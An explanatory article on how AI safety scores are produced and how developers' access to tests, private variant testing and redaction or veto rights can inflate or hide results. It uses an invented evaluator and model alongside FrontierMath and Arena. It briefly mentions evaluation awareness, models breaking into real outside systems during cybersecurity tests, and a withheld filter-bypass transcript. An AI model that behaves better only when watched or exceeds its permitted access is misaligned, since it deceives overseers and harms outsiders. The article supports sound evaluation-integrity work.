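# Transparency and developer access in AI safety evaluations and scorecards

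## How a safety score is produced and who controls each step

An AI safety scorecard is a published set of scores that compares AI models, or the companies that build them, on safety. Most of these models are large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. Few buyers, journalists or legislators can test the models themselves. A scorecard gives them short answers to questions such as whether a model will help someone plan a cyberattack, or whether its developer has a workable plan for what to do if the model behaves unsafely.

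The developer is the company that built the model. The evaluator is the person or body that runs the tests or judges the evidence, and it counts as independent if the developer does not control it. A laboratory that crash-tests cars can buy the car, but AI evaluators often have less access to what they test. A model's behaviour comes from its weights, a file of learned numbers. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, but only the developer holds those of a closed model, and everyone else sends requests to the developer's servers and reads the replies. The developer also holds the training data and most of the record of how the model behaved before release, so a scorecard can depend heavily on what the graded company agrees to supply.

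### Test scores, company grades and reviews

The most direct kind of safety score comes from tests in which an evaluator gives several models the same requests and counts how each one responds. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026) introduced a score that combines four public tests with one of the company's own. It measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

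Reviewers graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), working mostly from public material plus a survey that five of the nine answered, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The grades assess company conduct, and a company with good policies can still release a model that fails safety tests. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warned readers against treating a grade as a certificate of how safely any one model performs.

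A developer may also write its own argument that its models are safe enough and let an outsider look for flaws in it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) presents such an argument as numbered claims with a list of limitations. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of it for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. This kind of review produces a written judgement about one developer, without ranking it against others.

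One organisation can make more than one of these products. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's reviews separately from its own model tests, and marks each test "Partnership" or "No company involvement". Twelve of the fifteen test reports listed were partnerships. The other three cover models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese model families with open weights, which METR could test without asking anyone for access.

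The Future of Life Institute (2026) publishes its grades partly to create "reputational pressure", and Artificial Analysis wants its scores to guide people choosing a model. Both aims give a developer a reason to raise its score, either by making the model safer or by making it better at the test.

### Transparency to whom

People who call for transparency in AI evaluation may want openness to the public, to the evaluator, or to the developer being tested, and these goals can conflict.

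Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. If an evaluator publishes only its verdict, nobody outside can tell how thorough the investigation was. With the evidence, outsiders would still have to trust the evaluator not to lie, but they could assess its judgement calls for themselves, and a developer would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator.

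Developers reply that some evidence cannot be made public. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some of its safety information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Instead of publishing this information, it has begun to give a METR team access like an employee's, and METR will publish its conclusions. Earlier, for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR the full report and published a redacted version, with some material removed. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are developers, favors narrower access. It says assessors should get "only the minimum information necessary", with training data and weights protected.

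Openness to the developer means letting the company see the test, its results, or both. This kind of openness is awkward because developers can read anything released to the public. If an evaluator publishes its test questions so that other scientists can criticise them, every company it will grade can see them too. Keeping the questions from those companies therefore means keeping them from outside critics as well.

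### Six steps, with an invented model

A test score passes through six steps. The table shows the usual arrangement for each.

| Step | Who normally controls it | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the model version | The developer before release; the evaluator once the model is public | The developer knows exactly which version ran; others usually have only a name |
| Designing the test | The evaluator, or the developer for tests in its own reports | Everyone if the questions are public; otherwise the evaluator |
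| Running the test | The evaluator controls the prompts and tools; the developer controls the servers of a closed model | The evaluator sees the replies; the developer can see the traffic on its servers |
| Keeping the raw outputs | Whoever ran the test | The evaluator, and often the developer; the public only if someone releases them |
| Computing the score | Whoever publishes the scorecard | The public may see the formula, but needs the raw outputs to check the result |
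| Publishing | The evaluator, within any right the developer holds to redact or veto | A developer with such a right sees the full draft; the public sees what remains |

Grading a company involves similar stages but uses documents instead of replies. The table of contents in the Future of Life Institute report lists company selection, indicator selection, evidence collection and grading separately.

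A hypothetical case shows where the parties' interests conflict. A company called Corvid has built a closed model, Heron, and has agreed to let Plumb, an independent evaluator, test it before release. Plumb is preparing a scorecard on whether models refuse to help with cyberattacks.

Corvid first chooses a checkpoint, a saved version of the model from one point in its training or release, and sends it to Plumb three weeks before launch. That leaves time to repair whatever Plumb finds, but Corvid keeps training the model in the meantime, so users will get a version that Plumb never tested. If Plumb waited for the launch, it would test the real product, but too late for Corvid to hold anything back. OpenAI dealt with this for GPT-5 by giving outside assessors both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates, with the longest continuous period of access lasting two to three weeks, according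 to an indicator sheet from the Future of Life Institute (2025). The sheet also lists access with the normal safety filters on, access with the filters off, and access to a "helpful-only" model without the training that makes it decline harmful requests. Testing with the filters off measures what the model is able to do, while testing with them on measures what a user would encounter. Plumb cannot tell from the replies alone which version Corvid has connected. An attestation, a signed statement from hardware that a given program ran on given inputs, could in principle confirm which one it was.

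Plumb then designs the test. It writes 300 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones that sound similar, because a model that refused everything would otherwise get full marks. It shows Corvid a random fifth of each and keeps the rest as a held-out set, so that Corvid cannot train or tune the model on those items. Corvid's engineers report that 6 of the 60 "harmful" requests in their sample are ordinary coursework, which a safe model ought to answer. Plumb checks the 240 hidden "harmful" requests and finds 24 more with the same fault. If Corvid had not reported the problem, a model with perfect judgement would have scored only 90% on the harmful requests, because it would have refused 270 of the 300.

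Corvid has also learned what Plumb's requests look like, and nothing stops it from training Heron on a thousand imitations. Contamination is the presence of test items, answers or close variants in a model's training data. It can happen unintentionally, because developers gather training text from the web, where public tests are posted. Some evaluators withhold part of their method for these reasons or for security. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, ran the same attacks against four models and withheld some attacks. Secrecy does not remove every influence that developers have on a test, however. According to *HELM Safety* (2024), Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models built its public scorecard around a list of risks taken from developers' own acceptable-use policies. A hazard that no company had prohibited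 was therefore less likely to be tested.

To run the test, Plumb connects Heron to a harness, the prompts, tools and control software through which a model carries out a task. The result depends heavily on Plumb's elicitation, which is its effort to draw out the strongest behaviour the model can show. A half-hearted attempt can make a dangerous model look harmless. Heron may also recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and behave better than usual as a result. Anthropic's risk report lists among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

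Corvid has granted black-box access, so Plumb sees only Heron's outputs. Plumb must therefore send the 400 held-out requests to Corvid's servers, where Corvid could store them. Developers can promise not to store such requests. In its entry in the Future of Life Institute sheet, OpenAI offers "Zero Data Retention" on request, where technically feasible, but an outside evaluator can't directly confirm the deletion. Grey-box access would add some internal information, such as the reasoning Heron writes before it answers. White-box access would give Plumb the weights and the model's internal activity. If Corvid let Plumb copy the weights to Plumb's own machines, Plumb could keep the held-out set secret and search inside the model for signs of evaluation awareness.

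Plumb would then have to protect a file that Corvid's rivals would want. The danger is real, though the recorded cases could easily be used to overstate it. In a security update, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March 2026, and that in May attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they got nothing sensitive and calls both episodes near-misses. METR (2026) had already described its precautions. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and at the strictest level only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, which they discuss by codename.

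The raw outputs are the transcripts of what Heron wrote and did. Corvid wants them because it cannot fix a failure it has not seen. If Plumb hands them over, it reveals the held-out requests and will have to write new ones for the next model, but withholding them makes mistakes hard to catch. Incidents can also go unnoticed in transcripts the developer already holds, as happened at Anthropic. After its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it found a fourth in a further set of transcripts that it came across while assembling transcripts for METR.

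Plumb can now compute a score. Heron refused 192 of the 240 hidden requests that Plumb had labelled harmful, or 80%. The requests it answered included all 24 coursework questions, and removing those raises the figure to 192 of 216, or 89%. Corvid's complaint therefore rightly raised its score by nine points. But Heron also refused all 54 harmful requests left in the sample that Corvid saw. A model that refuses 89% of such requests would refuse 54 in a row less than once in 500 attempts, so Corvid has very probably tuned Heron to the sample. Plumb could correct the labels only because it had shown Corvid part of the test, but it had to keep most of the test hidden to detect the tuning.

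The weights in the formula can still change the ranking. Suppose that Heron answers 80% of the harmless requests, and that a rival, Egret, refuses 84% of the harmful ones and answers 88% of the harmless ones. If Plumb gives the two rates equal weight, Egret wins by 86 to 84.5. If refusals count double, Heron wins by 86 to 85.3. Scores also depend on how the requests are presented and who or what judges the replies. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page describes two ways of using HarmBench, a public test of 400 harmful requests. Its creators applied 16 attack methods to the requests and used an automatic classifier to judge the replies, while Stanford's HELM Safety sends the requests directly and uses a different judge. Two HarmBench scores may therefore not be comparable. The lab has released all 32,400 HELM Safety responses, from 81 models, so that others can examine the replies used to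 calculate the totals.

An average safety score can hide a poor result on an individual test. The Future of Life Institute (2025) used HELM Safety scores as one input to an earlier round of company grades. In that round, xAI's Grok-4 averaged 0.84 out of 1 across five tests but scored only 0.40 on one of them, HarmBench. Two of the eight companies had no HELM Safety score because Stanford had not evaluated the relevant models. Scales also differ in direction. The Center for AI Safety averages six tests into a risk index from 0 to 100, on which lower is better (CAIS, *AI Safety Newsletter #66*).

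The last step is publication. Corvid will publish its own account in a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards at release, and will decide which results to include. Plumb's report is separate, but Corvid may have a say in that too under their contract. Anthropic, for example, had the right to veto the review by Jurkovic and colleagues or redact any part of it, though it made no redactions. Corvid asks Plumb for two redactions. The first is a transcript containing a working method for getting past Heron's filters, and Plumb agrees at once. The second is the comparison between the requests that Corvid saw and those it did not, which Corvid says would reveal how it trains its models. If Plumb agrees to that as well, the public will see Heron's 89% without the best evidence of how Corvid prepared for the test.

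## What developers may see of a test before they are scored

Plumb, the fictional evaluator, showed Corvid a fifth of its test requests and hid the rest. Real evaluators show developers anything from a description of the method to the complete answer key. Each additional piece of information helps a developer both correct the test and prepare for it.

### From the method to the answer key

At a minimum, an evaluator can disclose its method, including what the test measures, how it presents the questions and which tools the model may use. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, does this for FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reproduces the full instructions that models receive, including a 30-second limit on running the code that produces the answer. Developers can use such details to spot a harness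 that handicaps their models. When Epoch tested xAI's Grok 4, for example, it adopted xAI's recommended limit on the length of each reply. A description of the method is hard to abuse, although a developer could train a model to recognise the standard instructions and behave well whenever they appear.

Sample items show a developer what the evaluator means by its categories. Corvid needed only 60 requests to discover that Plumb had labelled ordinary coursework as harmful. Samples are much less likely to reveal rare faults. If only 3 of Plumb's 300 harmful requests had been faulty, a random sample of 60 would have missed all three about half the time. Developers can also use released questions to generate similar ones and train on those. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* (2026), which Canada's AI safety institute wrote for the country's industry department, warns of this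 risk.

Scoring code decides whether a reply passes. A developer that has it can reproduce a score and find errors that the questions alone would not reveal. In January 2026, Epoch found a fault in its grader for one FrontierMath problem and had to give credit for correct answers from GPT-5 Pro and several versions of GPT-5.2. But a developer may also train against the scorer. If an automatic judge decides which replies are harmful, a developer with a copy can generate thousands of replies, keep the ones that pass and train on them. The model then learns the judge's mistakes along with its good decisions.

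A developer that has the full set of questions can check every item and run the whole test in-house, months before anyone publishes a score. It can also train on the questions. A subtler abuse is to run the test after every change to the model and keep only the changes that raise the score. A later search of the training data would not reveal this, because the questions were never in it.

Developers who see the answers to a test can challenge errors in the answer key, but their models may also memorise the correct answers. An evaluator can reduce this risk on a test of knowledge or skill by sharing only the questions. This doesn't work for a test of refusals, because developers already know that a model should refuse a request for help with attacking a power station. For tests of dangerous knowledge, the answers are themselves hazardous.

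### Four protections and their limits

SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests whether AI models could help someone cause biological harm, set out its rules on this in *Principles and Practices for Model Assessment* (2026). It shares its held-out tasks with no outside body, and regularly compares how models do on those tasks and on the rest. The same comparison pointed to Corvid's tuning.

The comparison works only if the two groups of tasks are equally hard, so an evaluator should divide them at random. The hidden tasks must also stay off the developer's servers, which is easier with an open model. Epoch ran DeepSeek-V3.2 through another company, Fireworks, for data security. So many requests failed there that Epoch scored the model on only 100 randomly chosen problems from the main set, which made the score less precise.

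SecureBio also adds canary strings, which are unique runs of characters, to its test files. If the files leak onto the web, SecureBio can search for the strings, and developers can discard any document that contains one before training. This protects against accidental training on the test, but it fails if someone reposts a question without the string or if a developer doesn't filter.

SecureBio also has a rule to report only overall statistics, so that developers cannot pick out particular tasks and optimise for them. It withholds the solutions and other scoring information for the private tests it runs on developers' behalf. But Corvid could not have discovered the mislabelled coursework from an overall percentage alone.

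Finally, SecureBio forbids companies to train on any part of its evaluations. Such a ban gives the evaluator grounds for complaint, but outsiders can rarely see the training data, so they may never learn of a breach. SecureBio says its procedures would prevent harmful misuse even if a company broke the contract, and it reserves the right to decline a test if it finds the protections inadequate. It seems right to treat a contract as a supplement to secrecy.

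AILuminate, a safety test from the industry consortium MLCommons, gives developers much more practice material. It grades chatbots from Poor to Excellent on their responses to prompts in 12 categories of hazard. According to *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), MLCommons wrote 12,000 practice prompts and another 12,000 confidential ones for the official grade. It published a tenth of the practice set, supplies the full set on request, and holds further prompts in reserve to replace old ones.

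A hidden set of this kind will catch a model that has memorised the practice prompts, but it is less good at catching one that has learned their style. If both sets are worded in similar ways, a model trained to refuse anything worded that way could do well on the hidden set and still help a criminal who writes differently. Developers also have a good deal of inside knowledge of AILuminate's design, since its authors include employees of Google, Meta and Nvidia, and its working group chose the hazards by consensus.

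### OpenAI and FrontierMath

FrontierMath measures mathematical ability, not safety, but few evaluators have published as much about what a developer could see. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved 25% of the problems, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. The following month, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except for a held-out set of 50, still in preparation, for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch could test any company's models but needed OpenAI's written permission to show the questions and answers to anyone else.

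Epoch had needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about it. Epoch admitted that it should have been more open with them. One of its staff said publicly that OpenAI had made only a verbal agreement not to train on the material.

The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, called the held-out set an illusion. He argued that if Epoch could find mathematicians to solve the 50 problems, OpenAI could pay others to do the same, while its rivals would see nothing in advance. Romer also predicted that OpenAI would never allow Epoch to assess o3 independently. That was too pessimistic, because Epoch later published its own results for OpenAI's models, which differed from those OpenAI had reported. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness, more computing power, or a different selection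 of problems.

Epoch later improved the arrangement. It added a harder group of problems, Tier 4, and hid some of them from OpenAI completely. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had access to all 290 private problems in the main set (Tiers 1–3) and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4 it had 28 of the 48 private problems, with solutions. Romer's objection therefore still applies to the main set, but not to the other 20 problems in Tier 4. The results for two OpenAI models were:

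| Model | Problems | Solved, where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

If OpenAI had trained on the material, its models should have done better on the problems it could see. In Tier 4 they did worse, and Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reported "no evidence of over-fitting" for GPT-5.2 Pro. In the main set, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points higher on the problems with known solutions, but Epoch found that the difference was not statistically significant. With 53 held-out problems, the margin of error on the difference is about 15 points either way, so the result is compatible with no advantage or with one of 20 points.

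The Tier 4 figures are less reassuring than they look, because the hidden problems may be easier than the others. Running other companies' models on both groups would help settle this, since those companies had access to neither. The hidden problems are also slightly less secret than they were, because Epoch tested GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website, so all of them passed through OpenAI's servers.

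Secrecy also made errors harder to find. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out in June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch repaired 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the collection. Only 12 problems were public, so outside mathematicians had little chance of finding these errors sooner, and OpenAI was the only developer that could check the answer key. Publication would have helped, but it doesn't guarantee that errors are caught quickly. One of the public problems was also wrong, and several models had been correctly answering the misstated version before Epoch fixed it in January 2026.

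### Private scores and the best of ten

A developer can gain an advantage without seeing any test questions if it can see several scores and choose which one to make public. Suppose Corvid trains ten equally safe versions of Heron, each of which would refuse 89% of harmful requests in the long run. Plumb tests all ten in private, and Corvid releases the version with the highest score.

Suppose the random error in each measured score follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, which is about right for a test with 216 valid requests. The highest of ten scores will then be, on average, 1.54 standard deviations, or about 3 points, above the true value. Corvid can therefore expect to publish 92% for a model whose true score is 89%. With 27 versions, the gain would be about 4 points. If Plumb retested the highest-scoring version on fresh requests, its expected score would fall back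 to 89%.

In practice the versions will differ. If their true refusal rates also vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the version with the best score will beat the average by about 4.4 points, and half of that lead will be luck. Private testing can therefore help a developer find a better model but also inflate that model's score.

This effect was central to a 2025 dispute over Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website where people compare replies from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. The site ranks models by these votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants there in a single month before it released Llama 4, while Google had tested 10 in the first three months of the year. Only the developer saw the private scores. According to the paper's conference version, one model entered the public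 ranking in second place after Meta's tests.

Estimates of the gain from testing multiple variants differ widely. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points, although a summary in the same paper still gives about 100 points for 10 variants. Arena replied that its own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in. In its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objected that the original simulation mixed luck with real differences between variants, and argued that helping developers choose their best model is part of a benchmark's job.

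Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one model to the site. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena answered that the margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer exploits this noise when it picks the best of many scores. The margins imply a standard deviation of about 11 points. By the same arithmetic as for Heron, the best of 27 equally good variants would gain a little over 20 points until fresh votes arrived.

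Even a real difference between variants may not be the kind that users need. Arena's voters might favour a chatty style, for instance, and a developer could select for that. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from none to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built to resemble the site, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the benefit on other tasks was limited. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so it can't stand in for live votes from people. The objection is fair, but the experiment still shows that a model can improve a lot on one kind of test without improving much elsewhere.

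The two sides also disagreed about who had access. Singh and colleagues said that only a few favoured companies knew they could test many variants. Several of these researchers worked for Cohere, a developer with its own models on the site. Arena said that its policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test many variants if there was capacity, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere that year. The programmer Simon Willison complained that Arena's first responses missed the main point, that developers could test dozens of models and make only the best one's score public.

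Arena now corrects for lucky test scores but still lets developers test several variants and receive the results in private. Under the April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, any model that a developer tested anonymously carries a "preliminary" score after release until it has enough fresh votes. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently and set a public limit on private tests, such as three variants at a time. Fresh votes may be enough for a ranking of popular chatbots, but readers of a safety scorecard would also want to know if nine versions had failed before the tenth passed.

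### How much to publish

Publishing a test in full lets anyone look for errors and gives every developer the same view of the test, but it also leads to contamination. The Canadian institute tries to combine openness with secrecy. It asks evaluators to publish their purpose, methods, settings, uncertainty and conflicts of interest, and *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, calls the Canadian piece "a case for maximum transparency". But the Canadian institute is far more cautious about publishing the questions themselves. It argues that only withholding a large proportion of a test can substantially reduce contamination, and says that evaluators have not agreed on how large.

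The Canadian institute also distinguishes three audiences. The public should get enough information to understand a result, trusted bodies such as government institutes can receive more sensitive material under controls, and developers may need detailed findings to fix their models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* likewise proposes three levels of disclosure for biological tests.

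*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to keep questions or answers private to reduce contamination. This guidance, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of nine countries and the European Union, also advises them to inspect a test's items by hand where possible before relying on it. They cannot do so if another organisation keeps the items secret. Giving access to a trusted body, such as a government institute, would ease this conflict because it could inspect the items on everyone's behalf. Such a review might have caught many of FrontierMath's errors without showing the problems to any developer.

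An evaluator can also inflate a score by trying many prompts and reporting the best result. To prevent this, the network suggests using a handful of items for first experiments, 70–80% for adjusting the prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. Under the same division, developers' engineers could help adjust the harness on the larger part, as xAI did in a small way for Grok 4, without ever seeing the items used for the final score.

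Evaluators could also publish old questions after replacing them, so that outsiders can check past scores. This is practical for AILuminate, which has prompts in reserve, but harder for FrontierMath, where a single problem can take a specialist days to solve. An evaluator that withholds material can still disclose who has seen it. SecureBio has promised to state which of its evaluations it keeps private, which it shares with collaborators and which are public. When OpenAI announced o3's FrontierMath score in December 2024, Epoch had not yet told readers that OpenAI held the problems and most of the answers.

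## What developers may do before results are published

Plumb has finished testing Heron, and Corvid has asked Plumb to remove two passages from the report. Redaction is one of several rights a developer may have between the end of a test and publication. From weakest to strongest, these rights are advance notice, correction of facts, a published reply, redaction of secrets, approval of the text, and a veto over the whole report.

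### From advance notice to a veto

A developer with advance notice learns the results before the public does but cannot change them. If Plumb has found a way past Heron's filters, Corvid can fix the filters before criminals read about it. Security researchers have long given software companies this kind of warning. In a document published in September 2026, OpenAI proposed that AI labs also get time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). But people keep using the faulty model in the meantime. Corvid could also spend the time training Heron to refuse the particular requests that Plumb reported, which would do little to make Heron safer when it receives other requests.

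A fixed deadline limits how long publication is delayed. European Union law requires a credit-rating agency to tell a company the main grounds for its rating at least a full working day before publication, so that the company can point out factual errors. A developer can spot a wrong number in a day but may need weeks to repair a model.

A right to correct facts lets the developer point out mistakes while the evaluator decides what to change. Corvid's complaint about the coursework questions showed the value of this. But developers have little reason to report errors in their favour. Suppose Plumb's automatic judge misclassified 20 of Heron's replies to the 216 valid requests, marking ten refusals as answers and ten answers as refusals. The errors cancel out, so the score of 89% is right. If Corvid reports only the ten answers marked as refusals and Plumb corrects them, the score rises to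 94%. Plumb can guard against this by rechecking a random sample of all the replies after each complaint.

Public indexes commonly let developers comment before publication. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on how much they disclose, and the 2025 AI Agent Index, a catalogue of AI agents and their safety documentation, both did this. The Future of Life Institute asks for information earlier, through a company survey, and counts engagement with the survey as one of its 37 indicators, so a company that doesn't respond can score lower.

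A published reply shows readers the developer's objections without changing the evaluator's text. US government auditing standards require auditors to obtain the views of the officials they audit, including any planned corrective action, and to print or summarise them in the report. If the officials refuse to comment, the auditors can publish without their comments. Auditors who disagree with the comments must explain why, which matters because a reply may contain claims that readers cannot check. For example, Corvid could say that it has already fixed every fault, and only Plumb could test that.

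Redaction is easiest to justify when publication would cause harm. Corvid, for example, asked Plumb to remove the transcript of a working attack. Trade secrets are harder to judge, because the same passage can reveal both how a company trains its models and how badly one of them behaved. It therefore matters who decides what to redact, and whether the report shows that something was removed.

If the developer must approve the text, it can catch secrets that an evaluator would not recognise, and it may share more information as a result. But requiring approval also lets the two sides bargain over wording. Plumb might change "Heron helped with attacks" to "Heron sometimes gave incomplete refusals" to get the report published. Readers can see where text has been blacked out, but they can't tell from the report that wording has been softened.

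A veto lets the developer stop the report from being published. Its defenders can argue that some companies would otherwise refuse to give outside evaluators access, and that a veto may go unused, as Anthropic's did in METR's review of its risk report. But an evaluator who knows about the veto has a reason to write cautiously even if the developer never uses it. A right of approval has much the same effect if the developer can withhold approval for any reason.

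### OpenAI's contract terms

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. One clause lets testers use their work for research, publication or teaching if the use is not commercial, they do not disclose OpenAI's confidential information without permission, and they submit the work to OpenAI for "review and approval in writing" before publication.

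OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and check facts, but the clause does not limit the review to those purposes. The excerpts set no deadline for OpenAI's answer and offer the tester no appeal, so on paper OpenAI could stop a report by not replying.

The definition of confidential information makes this power broader. It covers any model that OpenAI has not released to the general public by the proposed publication date, the outputs of that model, and anything the tester created or discovered by using it. Each version or snapshot counts as a model.

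If Corvid used the same terms, the transcripts and the 89% score would remain confidential even after Heron went on sale, because Corvid never released the checkpoint that Plumb tested. Plumb could run the test again on the public version, but if Corvid had repaired a serious fault in the meantime, the new results would not reveal it. Readers would not learn how close Corvid had come to releasing a dangerous model.

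Another excerpt makes the terms of the agreement confidential too. A tester whose report OpenAI rejected might therefore have been unable to explain that OpenAI had the right to reject it. OpenAI reduced this problem by publishing the excerpts.

Another excerpt is less restrictive, and it appears to come from a different kind of agreement, since it uses different names for the parties. It lets researchers publish noncommercial results from generally available versions. It also ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, but a developer may have replaced the model several times by then.

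OpenAI has a reasonable case for its approach. It says confidentiality agreements allow it to share non-public information, and it let several of the organisations testing GPT-5 read the model's reasoning. It offers to pay every assessor and says payment never depends on the results. It also names three reports published after its review: METR's and Irregular's on GPT-5 and Apollo Research's on o1. But OpenAI doesn't say how many other reports it rejected or changed, and a list of approved reports can't show this.

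OpenAI may since have moved towards weaker rights. According to Constantin, the September 2026 document lets labs request redactions, which is a weaker right than approving the text. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which staff from four outside organisations work inside the company, with protocols for resolving disputes and for "publication and responsible disclosure periods". One of the four, a nonprofit called Transluce that studies AI behaviour, promised in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* to provide independent insights to the public as well as the company after six weeks of work.

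A company can also influence a report while its authors are still gathering evidence. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, another of the four, must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches it but isn't on an approved list. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and can ask the company for statements about things they have learned informally. An assessor who relies on such a statement may publish the company's account of a problem instead of the employee's.

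### What other companies reported

The Future of Life Institute collected publication terms for its 2025 indicator sheet, mostly from the companies themselves.

| Developer | Reported terms for outside evaluators |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | May publish after company review and possible redaction |
| OpenAI | Need approval to publish tests done before release; need none for independent tests of the released model |
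| xAI | May publish after company review or possible redaction |
| Z.ai | May publish without company approval once the model is out |
| Google DeepMind | No right to publish listed; company staff write the reports |

Google DeepMind's outside evaluators chose their own methods but handed over their analyses and raw data. The company's experts then rated the severity of the findings and wrote them up. OpenAI also writes its own summaries for its system cards and has the final say over them, but it first shows each summary to the evaluator, who confirms the facts. The sheet has no information on outside testing at Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud.

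Z.ai, a Chinese developer, reported the most permissive terms. However, the only evaluator it named is an academy under China's industry ministry, which might not publish criticism even if the company has no control over it. Google DeepMind and xAI did not name their evaluators, which makes an unpublished assessment much harder to notice because journalists don't know whom to ask.

### Rules written by evaluators

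The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, has written a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for independent assessments. One condition is that the developer must not exercise "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, has published an account of how it applies the standard.

SecureBio chooses its own methods and controls the analysis, interpretation and writing. It shows developers its report before publication so they can identify confidential business information for redaction, but developers "have no authority to redact our results to conceal performance or unfavorable findings". SecureBio also withholds hazardous biological details on its own initiative, using a fixed list of dangerous topics or advice from academics, civil society and governments. Whenever it redacts material, it states whether the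 omission affects its conclusions.

OpenAI's 2025 clause bars testers from publishing without the company's agreement, while SecureBio's rules let developers comment on a report but don't require their consent to publish it. SecureBio has nevertheless tested OpenAI's models before release and published its own report on one of them, GPT-5.5. Presumably OpenAI either accepted different terms or approved the report, and knowing which would help readers judge the report's independence.

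Corvid also asked Plumb to cut the comparison between the requests Corvid saw and those it did not, and SecureBio's rule would help Plumb here too. Plumb could remove any description of Heron's training and still publish that Heron refused 100% of the harmful requests in the sample and 89% of the hidden ones, because those figures expose no technique.

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks for similar protections for evaluators who work inside companies. It would give them full editorial control and allow only temporary redactions, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, individual privacy, security or public safety. Intellectual property is the easiest of these grounds to interpret too broadly, so SecureBio's ban on hiding unfavourable findings would be a useful addition.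 The letter also asks companies to let evaluators report where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff. The heads of Artificial Analysis and FAR.AI, which both publish safety scores, signed in a personal capacity.

A developer can also influence a report without having formal rights over it. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 does not address the threat of losing future access. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to write a more favorable report. Bak-Coleman also found that the standard's checklist covers whether staff currently work for the developer, but not whether they recently did or are discussing a job there. One evaluator on a METR assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, and METR could still correctly answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment.

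The Forum could close the gap about jobs by adding a question. Evaluators' dependence on future access is much harder to remove, because they can't study a closed model's internal records without the company's cooperation. The Forum's letter asks for protection against retaliation and for funding that would continue after an unflattering report, but a company could still decline to renew an agreement and give some other reason.

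### What a veto does to the public record

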